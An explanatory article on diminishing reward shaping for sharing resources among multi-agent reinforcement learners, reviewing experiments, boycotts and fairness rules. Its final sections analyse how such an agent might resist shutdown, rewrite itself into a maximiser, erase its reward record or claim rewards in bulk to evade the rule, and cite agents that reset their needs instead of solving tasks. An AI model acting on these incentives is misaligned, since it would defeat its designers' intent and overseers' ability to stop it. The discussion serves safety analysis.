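# Diminishing Reward Shaping for Non-Greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents

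## What is diminishing reward shaping, and how does it change what an agent wants?

Diminishing reward shaping is a method for training agents that share a resource, so that strong agents leave some of it for weaker ones. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. When an agent has recently collected a lot, the method reduces the reward it learns from for collecting more. Sun, Chang and colleagues at National Taiwan University introduced the method in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (2018) and tested it in small grid-world games.

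### Strong agents and weak agents

Research on several agents learning side by side normally assumes that they are equally capable. Sun and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, since different agents may not share a framework or training data. In their example of autonomous cars in heavy traffic, cars that decide faster and accelerate better keep overtaking, and a less capable car gets stuck or barely moves. This can happen without any car being hostile, because the most capable cars can take nearly all the road just by being good at getting ahead.

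An early advantage can also grow. *DECAF* (2025), a later work on fair allocation, includes a test game called Matthew, in which ten agents chase three resources and four start out larger than the rest. Each time an agent collects a resource, it becomes a little bigger and faster, which helps it reach the next one first.

One remedy is to make each agent care about everybody's reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in 2017 by training each agent on the sum of all the agents' rewards. Sun and colleagues object that every agent must then see what the others receive, which could be very costly to arrange. More recent work has kept the same appetite for information: *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) describes a calculation of how much fairness would improve if a resource went to some other agent instead. Sun and colleagues wanted a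 rule that an agent could apply using its own record alone, and they set themselves five design criteria:

- Strong agents should not grab as much as they can when there is enough to go round. This is what the authors mean by "non-greedy".
- Strong agents should still end up with more than weak ones. The authors call this non-homogeneous equality, and they regard an exactly equal split as undesirable.
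- No agent should need to know what rewards the others have received.
- The method should be simple and cheap to compute.
- It should work with most reinforcement learning algorithms, and a designer should be able to set how non-greedy the agents are.

### What a reinforcement learner maximises

At each time step an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It tries to make the discounted return as large as possible:

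r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Sun and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The agents use Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each agent has its own neural network, called a deep Q-network, to produce these estimates, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This makes training simple, but the environment keeps shifting because when one agent changes its behaviour, the best behaviour for the others may change too.

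In reinforcement learning, the greedy action is the one with the highest estimated value. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the common "epsilon-greedy" policy, which picks the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise, so that the agent keeps exploring. Sun and colleagues train their non-greedy agents with this policy, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 over time. The agents are non-greedy only in the everyday sense that they leave resources for others. They still seek the highest value they can find, and the method works by changing those values.

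### The rule

The change follows the economic idea of diminishing marginal utility, which is that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of money, where going from $0 to $10 feels bigger than going from $1,000 to $1,010.

Sun and colleagues turn this into a multiplication. Call what the environment pays the agent the actual reward, R. Each agent also keeps a running total I, its recent takings, which is the sum of its actual rewards over the last W time steps. W is the length of the window. The agent then learns from

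R′ = R × F(I)

where F is a function that never rises as I rises. The authors call R′ the mental reward, and they write of an agent that feels less satisfied by repeated success. The psychology is a figure of speech. In the Q-learning update, R′ simply takes the place of R.

Equation 7 in the 2018 paper contains a misprint. It sets F(I) equal to the sum of recent rewards, but that sum is I itself. As printed, the equation would make an agent's reward grow with its recent rewards, and an agent that had collected nothing lately would learn nothing from its next apple. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) state the rule correctly in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, with I as the windowed sum and F as a separate function of it.

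The 2018 paper tries three ways of shrinking the reward, each with a parameter τ:

- **Exponential:** the mental reward is R × e^(−I/τ). It starts falling with the first unit collected, and a larger τ makes the fall gentler.
- **Step:** the agent gets its full reward while I is at most τ, and 0 above that.
- **Negative step:** the agent gets its full reward while I is at most τ, and −1 above that.

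Every agent learns under the same rule, whether strong or weak. A weak agent seldom collects enough for the rule to affect it much.

### Three apples and a pause

Suppose one apple is available at every time step, each apple gives an actual reward of 1, and W = 3 and τ = 2, the values Sun and colleagues used for the negative step function in 2019. An agent that starts with nothing and takes every apple receives the following mental rewards.

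| Time step | Recent takings, I | Step | Negative step | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.22 |

From the fourth step on, I stays at 3 and the last row repeats for as long as the agent keeps collecting. Under the step function, the agent then learns from a reward of zero, even though it is still getting apples. If it pauses for one step, I drops to 2 and the next three apples each give full reward. An agent that repeatedly takes three apples and then pauses for one step therefore gets full reward on three steps out of four. No other pattern does better under the step function, because the last of any four apples in a row gives no reward.

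The negative step function gives a different answer if its formula is read literally. Both papers define the mental reward itself as −1, whatever the agent does on that step, so the agent loses 1 unit if it pauses while I is still 3. Taking three apples and pausing once then brings in 3 − 1 = 2 units every four steps. Taking two and pausing once never pushes I above 2, so the agent avoids the penalty and gets 2 units every three steps. If −1 were a multiplier instead, pausing would carry no penalty, because the reward being multiplied would be zero.

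The next table compares several repeating patterns by their average mental reward per time step over a long run.

| Pattern | Apples per step | Step | Negative step | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every apple | 1.00 | 0 | −1 | 0.22 |
| Take three, pause once | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Take two, pause once | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Take three, pause three times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

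Under the exponential function, the best pattern is to take three apples and then wait until the window is empty, which leaves half of the apples on the ground. Waiting helps because each apple lowers the value of any others the agent takes in the next three steps. This result is perhaps surprising, since the exponential function never cuts the reward to zero and so looks like the mildest of the three.

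### A limit on the rate of taking

The rule limits how fast an agent collects, but not how much it collects in total. In the step-function example, the agent takes 750 apples in 1,000 steps at full mental reward, and 7,500 in 10,000 steps. The window is also short, so after three steps without an apple, an agent that has gathered thousands is back at I = 0, the same as an agent that has gathered none.

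So the method represents "need" only as a threshold that the designer picks. The formula doesn't measure how much an agent requires to keep working or how badly off the others are. If the weak agent in the example picks up every apple that the strong one leaves, it gets 250 out of 1,000, and whether that is enough depends on facts the reward doesn't include. The strong agent's reward doesn't depend on the weak one's welfare either, so it would pause even if it were alone on the map and the apple went to waste.

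A cap on the rate fits the paper's criteria fairly well. The strong agent in the example ends up with three times as much as the weak one, instead of everything. The restraint also fades when resources are scarce, as intended. If an apple appears only on every second step, no agent can have more than two in a three-step window, so neither of the step functions ever cuts the reward. Even under the exponential function, taking every apple is then the best policy. A strong agent that can reach all the apples will take them all, and the weak agent gets no protection when it is most likely to get too little.

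### How it differs from ordinary reward shaping

"Reward shaping" usually means something else. When a reward is rare, such as a single point at the end of a maze, an agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore add small intermediate rewards as guidance. The danger is that the agent learns to pursue the guidance and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that scores each state, for example by its closeness to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

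R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. When the extra terms are discounted as usual and added up along any path, the potential gained on entering a state cancels the potential lost on leaving it. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect that amount, so it cannot make one policy look better than another. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in tasks that end, every final state must have zero potential, or an extra term remains. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

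Diminishing reward shaping changes which policy is best. It can be written as an addition to the reward, R − (1 − F(I)) × R, but the extra term does not cancel as it would in potential-based shaping. In the example with the step function, an agent that takes every apple loses one unit on every step from the fourth onwards, while an agent that takes three and pauses loses nothing, so the total depends on the policy. Taking every apple earns the most actual reward, but leaving a quarter of them earns the most mental reward. Sun and colleagues want the agent to learn different behaviour, whereas Ng and colleagues wanted to help it learn the same behaviour faster.

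The paper also combines the two methods. In a hunting game, where agents chase a prey across a grid, it adds a potential to the reward that rises as the agent gets closer to the prey, then multiplies the sum by F(I). This loses the guarantee that the potential won't change which policy is best, because F scales the potential terms by different amounts at different times and they no longer cancel.

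### What the agent has to remember

Standard reinforcement learning models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The agent can therefore ignore how it reached the current state. Diminishing rewards break this assumption, because the same apple in the same place may give a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what the agent collected earlier.

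Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it. If the robot's state does not record the outstanding request, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never. They fix this by adding the missing information to the state. Sun and colleagues do the same by giving each agent its own I as an extra input, which it does not share with the others. The agent can then tell whether the next apple will bring a reward.

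What it cannot always tell is how I will change. As the window slides forward, the newest reward enters and the oldest one drops out:

I(next) = I + (reward now) − (reward from W steps ago)

The agent sees the total, I, but not the reward that is about to drop out of the window. With W = 3 and I = 2, its last three rewards, oldest first, could be 1, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1. If it takes an apple now, I stays at 2 in the first two cases and rises to 3 in the last. The three cases look identical to the agent but lead to different futures. Adding I to what the agent observes therefore fixes the problem with the reward but doesn't fully restore the Markov property.

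The gap is harmless under the step function in the apple example, where the agent can follow the best pattern by pausing whenever I is 3. It matters under the negative step function, where the best pattern, two apples and a pause, keeps I at 2 the whole time. An agent that sees only I can't tell when to pause, because it must do the same thing every time I is 2. It either takes a third apple and gets the penalty, or pauses twice when one pause would do, and either mistake lowers its average from 0.67 to 0.50. A real agent also sees the map, which may help it tell when to pause.

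The complete fix would be to show the agent every reward in the window. With rewards of 0 or 1, that means 8 possible histories for W = 3 and 1,024 for W = 10, the window Sun and colleagues use in the hunting game. A single total is much more compact, and was probably a reasonable compromise for small experiments. Sun and colleagues did not prove that their agents converge on a stable policy, and left a better theoretical justification to future work. Moskovitz and colleagues studied rewards that shrink with each visit to a place, and proved that the usual recursive equation for values, which Q-learning relies on, cannot be written for them using reward and value alone. Their proof does not directly apply to Sun's method, because its window allows rewards to recover and theirs do not.

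## Did the trained agents share, and would a strong agent accept the rule?

Sun and colleagues tested the rule in two small games in which some agents move faster than others. The slower agents collected more when all the agents trained on diminishing rewards, at least while apples were plentiful. A year later, the same group pointed out that a strong agent collects less if it adopts the rule, so whoever trains it has a reason not to use the rule.

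### The two games

Both games take place on a grid and last 1,000 rounds. The agents start in the corners, and on each move they can step in one of four directions or stand still. They see the whole map, including each other's positions, but not how much the others have collected. The agents are unequal only in speed. With two players, the strong agent makes two moves per round and the weak agent makes one. With three players, the fastest makes three and the slowest makes one.

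The Gathering game is played on a 5 × 5 grid. Apples grow only on some of the central squares, so the agents keep competing for the same apples. Each apple is worth 1 and grows back five rounds after an agent picks it. The window W is also five rounds.

In Hunter Prey, the agents chase a single prey, which reappears somewhere on the map after one of them catches it. Here W is 10, and the potential added to the reward is 1 divided by the number of steps between the hunter and the prey.

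### How the authors measured sharing

The authors counted actual rewards, because mental rewards don't show who got the apples. Their first measure is the total all the agents collect. A new apple grows only after an agent picks the old one, so if a strong agent leaves an apple and nobody else takes it, the group ends up with less.

Their second measure is the entropy of the shares. If agent i ends the game with a share pᵢ of everything collected, the entropy is

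−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With two agents, an equal split gives 1 bit, an 80/20 split gives 0.72, and a game in which one agent takes everything gives 0.

Entropy is poorly suited to evaluating this method. It is highest when the shares are exactly equal, which the authors consider undesirable. It also gives an 80/20 split the same score whichever agent gets the 80, and it changes little with moderate inequality, since a 60/40 split still scores 0.97. A reader has to look at what each agent collected to check that strong agents still get more than weak ones.

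### The weak agents gained

In the two-player games, Sun and colleagues report a clear increase in what the weaker agent collected, along with a rise in entropy. A three-player version of Gathering gave similar results. Of the three functions, they recommend the step function because it worked over a wider range of thresholds. They found the exponential function harder to tune, probably because changing τ has a less direct effect.

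"Diminishing Reward Shaping for Non-Greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents" also states that, with the two step functions, raising τ generally makes the strong agent less greedy. By the paper's own definitions, raising τ should make it greedier, because an agent can collect up to τ within the window before the rule cuts its reward. In Gathering, a strong agent with two moves per round can pick at most 10 apples in five rounds, so at τ = 10 the rule would never affect it. The sentence may have the direction backwards, or training may have gone badly at low thresholds, where most apples bring no reward and an agent has little to learn from.

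The evidence is fairly thin. The authors present their results as bar charts without exact figures, and they don't say how many times they repeated the training. They also didn't test any rival method, even though they name one, Lerer and Peysakhovich's shared rewards, as the most relevant earlier work.

### Sharing stopped when apples were scarce

The authors also varied how quickly apples appear in Gathering, using the step function with τ = 6. The rule made the strong agent less dominant at a spawn rate of 1/5 but made no significant difference at 1/20. The authors count this as a success, because they want strong agents to hold back only once they are "satisfied".

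As in the earlier example with scarce apples, the strong agent probably seldom collected enough apples in a five-round window to pass the threshold of six. Suppose apples grow on nine central squares. At a rate of 1/5, each apple returns five rounds after an agent picks it, so the map produces up to nine apples per window, and a fast agent that takes most of them exceeds six. At 1/20, the map produces at most nine apples every 20 rounds, or just over two per window. Even an agent that takes all of them will rarely exceed six in a window, so the rule hardly ever affects it.

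So the result depends on the settings as well as the scarcity. If the designer lengthened the window to 20 rounds and kept τ at 6, an agent that swept the slow-growing map would go above the threshold again, and the rule would restrain it. A designer could protect weak agents when the resource is scarce, but would need to know roughly how fast it grows back.

### What the strong agent gives up

An agent that already trains on mental rewards has no reason to abandon the rule, because holding back earns it the most reward. But whoever decides how to train the agent might have one. A company that runs every car on the road can apply the rule to all of them, but if rival manufacturers each train their own cars, the maker of the fastest car gives something up by adopting it.

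Sun and colleagues objected in their 2019 paper on enforcing regulations that strong agents have no incentive to adopt diminishing rewards, because doing so lowers what they collect. In the short conference version, they add that when the other agents hold back, a strong agent that breaks the rule can collect even more.

"Diminishing Reward Shaping for Non-Greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents" measures the temptation in a larger game, with five agents on a 20 × 20 grid. The strong agent needs one time step to collect five apples, and the four weak agents need two. The regulation is the negative step function with W = 3 and τ = 2. The results are averages over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, run after training.

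When everyone follows the rule, each weak agent collects 796.2 apples on average and the strong agent collects 887.2. When the strong agent ignores the rule, it collects 1,110.0, which is 25% more. The weak agents then get 795.5 each.

When the strong agent held back, it collected 222.8 fewer apples, and each of the four weak agents collected only 0.7 more. The group's total fell by 220 apples. The paper reports no margin of error, so even the weak agents' small gain may be due to chance.

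The paper reports that the gap between strong and weak agents widens from 81.0 apples to 314.5 when the strong agent defects, though according to its table the first figure should be 91.0. Either way, nearly all of the widening comes from the strong agent getting more rather than the weak agents getting less. A measure of equality alone would not show this. When the strong agent complies, its share of the total falls from 26% to 22% and the entropy rises, although the weak agents are hardly better off.

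The weak agents may have gained so much less than in 2018 because they were already collecting about as fast as they could. Five agents on 400 squares are less likely to get in each other's way than two agents around the middle of a 25-square grid, so a strong agent that holds back may not free up much that the others can reach. The rule may also have held the weak agents back, since they trained under the same threshold. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it has no run in which all five agents ignore the rule.

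### Punishing agents that ignore the rule

Sun and colleagues propose a boycott as the remedy. It starts with a detector, a neural network that predicts from the sequence of rewards an agent has collected whether the agent is following the rule. They trained and tested it on 10,000 records of play, half from agents that followed the rule and half from agents that didn't. It was highly accurate, and more so with longer sequences.

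The compliant agents then learn to work against any agent that the detector flags. Agent i trains on

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − B × (Σⱼ Dⱼ Rⱼ) / (Σⱼ Dⱼ)

Dⱼ is 1 if the detector flags agent j and 0 if it doesn't, so the fraction is the average reward of the flagged agents on that step. The boycott ratio, B, sets the strength of the penalty. If the detector flags nobody, the formula divides by zero, and presumably the penalty is then zero. With one defector and B = 1.5, each apple the defector takes reduces every compliant agent's reward by the value of 1.5 apples. A compliant agent can therefore do better by beating the defector to an apple, even if that means passing up an easier one elsewhere.

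The table shows how many apples the agents collected in the five-agent game.

| Situation | Each weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the rule | 796.2 | 887.2 |
| Strong agent defects, no boycott | 795.5 | 1,110.0 |
| Boycott ratio 0.5 | 791.2 | 1,045.0 |
| Boycott ratio 1.0 | 777.8 | 969.0 |
| Boycott ratio 1.5 | 762.2 | 869.6 |
| Boycott ratio 2.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 |

Once the ratio reaches 1.5, the defector does worse than it would have by complying, though only by 17.6 apples, or 2%. Raising the ratio to 2.0 reduces each weak agent's total by another 59.1 apples but the defector's by only another 10. In a similar game with equally capable agents, a ratio of 1.0 was enough, so a stronger defector seems to require a harsher boycott.

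The boycott has its own incentive problem. Weak agents get 795.5 apples each if they tolerate the defector and 762.2 if they boycott it at a ratio of 1.5, so each loses 33 apples per episode by punishing it. If the threat works and the strong agent complies, each weak agent gets 796.2, which is 0.7 more than if it had done nothing. The authors write that compliant agents are "highly motivated" to take part, but in this game an owner who cared only about apples would have little reason to. They accept that a high ratio could drive agents out of compliance, and compare this to high tax rates increasing tax evasion.

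The boycott also requires agents to see how much a suspected defector collects. In the 2018 design, no agent needed to know what the others had received, which was one of its main attractions. The boycott also needs a large majority of agents to comply from the start, and in all the experiments at least 80% do. Sun and colleagues expect that if too few comply, the boycott will fail and everyone will eventually defect. They leave open how large the majority must be and what happens when the detector accuses the wrong agent.

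"Diminishing Reward Shaping for Non-Greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents" also tests whether compliance would be stable, but under a different rule, which limits agents to three apples at a time. Eight of ten agents always comply, and the other two can choose. Without a boycott, each of the two does better by defecting, whatever the other does. With a boycott ratio of 2, each does better by complying: it gets 728.1 apples instead of 481.0 if the other complies, and 683.1 instead of 677.8 if the other defects. Mutual compliance is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. This is encouraging, but the margin is small when the other agent defects, and the paper does not include the same test for diminishing rewards.

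### Sharing rewards between agents

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) included a response to defection in its method from the start. Sun and colleagues describe the method as a version of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates with a partner who cooperates and retaliates against one who doesn't. They object to the burden of letting agents see each other's rewards, although their own later boycott also needs some of that information.

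They also claim that the method works only in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss. This looks like a mistake, because the players' rewards in such a game always add up to the same amount, so an agent trained on the sum would have nothing to learn.

Sharing rewards doesn't necessarily spread resources evenly, either. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, compared several reward rules in a resource-collecting game, keeping everything else the same. When every agent received the average of all the rewards, the group collected the most, but one agent ended up always fetching the least valuable resource. It had no reason to do otherwise, because it received the same average as the others.

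They also tried a fairness rule that blends each agent's own reward with the lowest earner's. The results were about the same as when each agent pursued only its own reward. Both led to a more balanced split and a lower total. Self-interested agents already spread out fairly evenly in this game, so the fairness rule may have had little to correct.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with another rule based on diminishing returns. They apply diminishing returns to the total reward each agent can expect over the long run, whereas Sun and colleagues apply them to the last few steps. All the agents then train to maximise the sum of these adjusted totals. The parameter α sets how strongly the rule favours agents that are doing badly. At α = 1, an extra apple for an agent expected to collect 1,000 counts about a tenth as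 much as one for an agent expected to collect 100.

In an apple-harvesting game, this reduced inequality compared with training on the plain total, and the agents collected slightly more apples. In a second game, the gain in apples was minimal. Xu and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of their training converges towards a Nash equilibrium, a guarantee that diminishing reward shaping lacks. But their agents must see the full state of the game, and training became unstable when α was above 1. All the agents must also pursue the joint objective, so the owner of a strong agent could still do better by opting out.

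### Limits set outside the agent

If the environment enforces a limit, the owner of a strong agent can't opt out. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tried this with language models. Four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each sees how much all four tasks need and what they are worth, then makes one request. If the requests add up to more than 100, the system scales them all down in proportion. In some versions it also caps each request at 30, and in another it uses congestion pricing, which generally means charging more as demand rises.

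One model, GPT-4.1 Mini, did poorly without a limit when it was told to maximise everyone's welfare. Some agents took this as a reason to request far more than their own task needed, and efficiency was only 83%. A cap whose size the agents didn't know raised it to 96%, and congestion pricing raised it to 97%. Abdullah X compared these figures only after the main analysis and treats them as exploratory. When told to look after its own task, the same model reached 99.7% without a limit.

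Telling the agents the size of the cap had the side effect of leading some to request more than they needed. Among agents that needed less than 30 units and were told to maximise total welfare, requests for exactly 30 rose from 2 in 256 to 16 in 256. These requests disappeared when the agents were also told to request only what they needed.

The game lasts one round and doesn't test whether a cap protects weak agents from a stronger one. Still, an operator could apply the same idea by limiting how much an agent receives in each time window. That would limit how fast a strong agent could collect, however its owner had trained it. The operator would have to control the resource, which is realistic for a computing cluster but much harder for an open fishery. Sun and colleagues designed their boycott for situations where no such authority exists.

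## Is an agent with diminishing rewards a satisficer?

An agent trained with diminishing rewards is not a satisficer in the usual sense, because it still seeks the best outcome it can find, measured in mental reward. A satisficer seeks only an outcome that is good enough. AI researchers have long debated whether satisficers would be safer than maximisers, and only some of the problems they found apply to this method.

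### Three meanings of "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. It can be understood as a rule about when to stop searching. For example, someone looking for a flat might decide what would be acceptable and take the first one that qualifies, because viewing every flat in the city would take too long.

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) uses "satisficer" differently. Armstrong's satisficer has a target for its expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If it values each paperclip at 1 and has a target of 9, it meets the target once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips.

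The third meaning puts the limit inside the utility. The agent always maximises, but paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to it. A commenter on the essay wrote the two versions as formulas, with E for the expected value:

- A target for expected utility: min(E[paperclips], 9)
- A cap on utility: E[min(paperclips, 9)]

The two agents treat gambles differently. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would be content with this gamble, even though it will almost certainly get nothing. The capped maximiser counts the prize as only 9 paperclips, so it values the gamble at almost nothing and would rather make nine paperclips.

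But the capped maximiser has trouble stopping. If it is 90% sure that it has ten paperclips, its expected utility is 8.1, and it can still raise that by becoming more certain. Armstrong worries that such an agent would count its paperclips obsessively.

### A cap that keeps renewing

Sun and colleagues' agent is closest to the capped maximiser. It looks for the action with the highest expected mental reward, and there is no level of reward at which it stops trying to improve. Under the step function its mental reward is capped, but the cap renews as the window moves, so in the earlier example the agent is sated for only one step in every four.

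The other two functions fit the description less well. Under the exponential function, the agent is never sated because another apple always adds some reward. The negative step function not only caps the reward but also penalizes the agent for having too much.

The cap also doesn't limit a large reward that arrives all at once, because F depends on what the agent collected before the current step. Suppose an agent under the step function, with W = 3, τ = 2 and an empty window, can take either one apple or a one-in-ten chance of 20 apples. The gamble is worth 2 units on average. If the agent won, it would get no reward for the next three steps, but that lowers the average by at most 0.3, so it should gamble. An agent whose utility was capped at three apples would value the gamble at only 0.3 and take the sure apple. The problem doesn't arise in Sun's apple games, where each apple is worth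 1, but the method would do little to make an agent cautious about large, unlikely rewards.

### Would it turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may well become a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so becoming a maximiser is at least as good for reaching the target. If the target needs a complicated strategy and rewriting is easy, the simplest plan may be to become a maximiser first and work out the strategy afterwards.

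One commenter asked why an agent that was already doing well enough would bother to become a maximiser. Another, BruceyB, answered with an example about a game show. Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or reaches a final round, where she can accept 9 or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because they meet her target, so her expected total is 8.5, which is too low. She can meet her target only by turning herself into a maximiser before the toss, because she will then hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to 9.

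The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong accepts this but draws the worrying conclusion that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations.

Another reply puts the cap inside the utility function. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, Sally's expected utility is 8.5 whether or not she holds out, so she gains nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong answers that this agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. The two sides eventually agreed that they had been using "satisficer" differently.

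The second reply works for Sun's agent. The agent already maximises mental reward, so the only change to worry about is a switch to maximising actual reward. That switch would make it do much worse by its own measure, because under the step function an agent that takes every apple soon earns no mental reward.

Several commenters also suggested that a satisficer could build a maximiser to work for it. Diminishing rewards don't rule this out, because an agent's recent takings include only what it receives itself. A helper could gather apples without affecting the agent's mental reward. The helper might then accumulate the apples, leaving them just as unavailable to the weak agents.

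In 2015 Armstrong argued that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. If an agent needs only one paperclip and can make it by pressing a button, it would meet its target just as well if it took over a factory before pressing the button. Nothing in a satisficer's goal requires it to do only the minimum necessary, though designers may imagine that it will.

Sun's agent is better defined because it must choose whatever earns the most mental reward. But when it pauses, it's again unclear whether it will stand still or wander about, since both earn the same reward if it can get back to the apples in time. If it could block the weak agent's path, it might have a reason to, because that would keep an apple in place until its own reward recovered.

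### Do satisficers seek power?

Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself may tend to keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Its example is a simplified game of Pac-Man in which Pac-Man either dies or survives to eat a cherry or an apple.

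The three endings can have the values 10, 5 and 0 in six possible orders. Suppose the satisficer's threshold is 3. In two of the orders death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass the threshold, so it survives half the time. Overall, it survives in two cases out of three. A maximiser survives equally often on average, because death has the highest value in two of the six orders. Satisficing doesn't change the survival rate here because two of the three endings involve surviving.

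The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger set that contains n copies of it. A copy is a part of the larger set that becomes the small set when certain outcomes swap labels. Reassigning any utility function's values among the outcomes in every possible way produces many versions of that function. At least n times as many of these versions make the agent favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. This holds for maximisers, satisficers and many other agents, including quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. So if gaining power opens up many more outcomes, most versions of the utility function will make the agent favour gaining it.

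The theorem requires a finite set of options that stays the same when the labels are swapped. "Most" refers to a count of reshuffled utility functions, which may not resemble the ones designers write. The agent must also be able to reach the relevant outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that a deep Q-network, the type of learner Sun and colleagues used, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its reward can't get it to the other rooms.

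Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such theorems show much about danger from AI. His main target is an earlier theorem by Turner and others, but he expects many of his objections to carry over to its successors. He makes three of them:

- Keeping options open is a long way from disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save whales also benefits from having more options.
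- A designer could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would then choose to go there. If a clever agent would see through the trick, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.
- An agent acts on the values it has, and not on reshuffled versions of them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street, and it doesn't matter how many rearrangements of his values would have him rob her.

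The third objection seems the strongest, because the theorem counts possible sets of values without accounting for how likely an agent is to have them. But Thorstad is confident in advanced AI partly because of its ability to learn what people value, and he grants that a hand-written reward can go badly wrong. Diminishing reward shaping uses a hand-written reward, and a small Q-network has no moral understanding to correct it.

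Sun's agent has a more direct reason to avoid being switched off. Its cap keeps renewing, so it always has more reward to collect, whereas a capped maximiser that is certain of its nine paperclips loses nothing if someone switches it off. In the step-function example with γ = 0.99, the agent's future rewards are worth about 75 units at any time, and it would lose them all if it were shut down. The agents in the grid games can't resist being switched off, but a more capable agent might, unless its designer added a separate penalty for gaining power.

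### Could the agent clear its own record?

An agent that maximises mental reward could also benefit from erasing the record of its recent takings. Sun's agents have no action that does this, but a more capable agent might find a way to do so if it could access the stored record.

The table shows the best long-run averages per time step in the apple example, with W = 3 and τ = 2. In the middle row, the agent can reset its record but collects nothing on the step when it does so.

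| | Step: mental reward | Step: apples | Exponential: mental reward | Exponential: apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Reset takes one step | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Reset takes no time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the step function, a reset that takes one step is useless, because a one-step pause already restores the full reward. A reset helps when the window is longer. With W = 10, an agent that waits can collect only three apples at full reward every 11 steps, while one that resets can collect three every four steps. Under the exponential function, resetting helps even with the short window. If the reset takes no time, the agent takes every apple.

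An agent might avoid the rule without tampering if it could choose when to receive its reward. Suppose it stores apples and claims the reward for four at once. All four count in full, and the earlier rewards drop out of the window while it gathers the next four. It can then take every apple and average 1 unit per step under both functions. Sun's Gathering game prevents this by giving the reward for each apple when the agent picks it up.

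### Agents that could reset their needs

The nearest experiment uses a homeostatic reward, which pays an agent for keeping its internal needs close to an ideal level. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe the distance from that level as a "drive" and define the reward as the amount by which the drive falls:

r = d(before) − d(after)

Food therefore rewards a hungry animal, but gives a negative reward to one that has already had enough.

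In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three needs that grew over time. The agents could relieve these needs by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal to earn a separate reward. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. They solved a second task in 20 of 20 runs without the action and in 0 of 20 with it.

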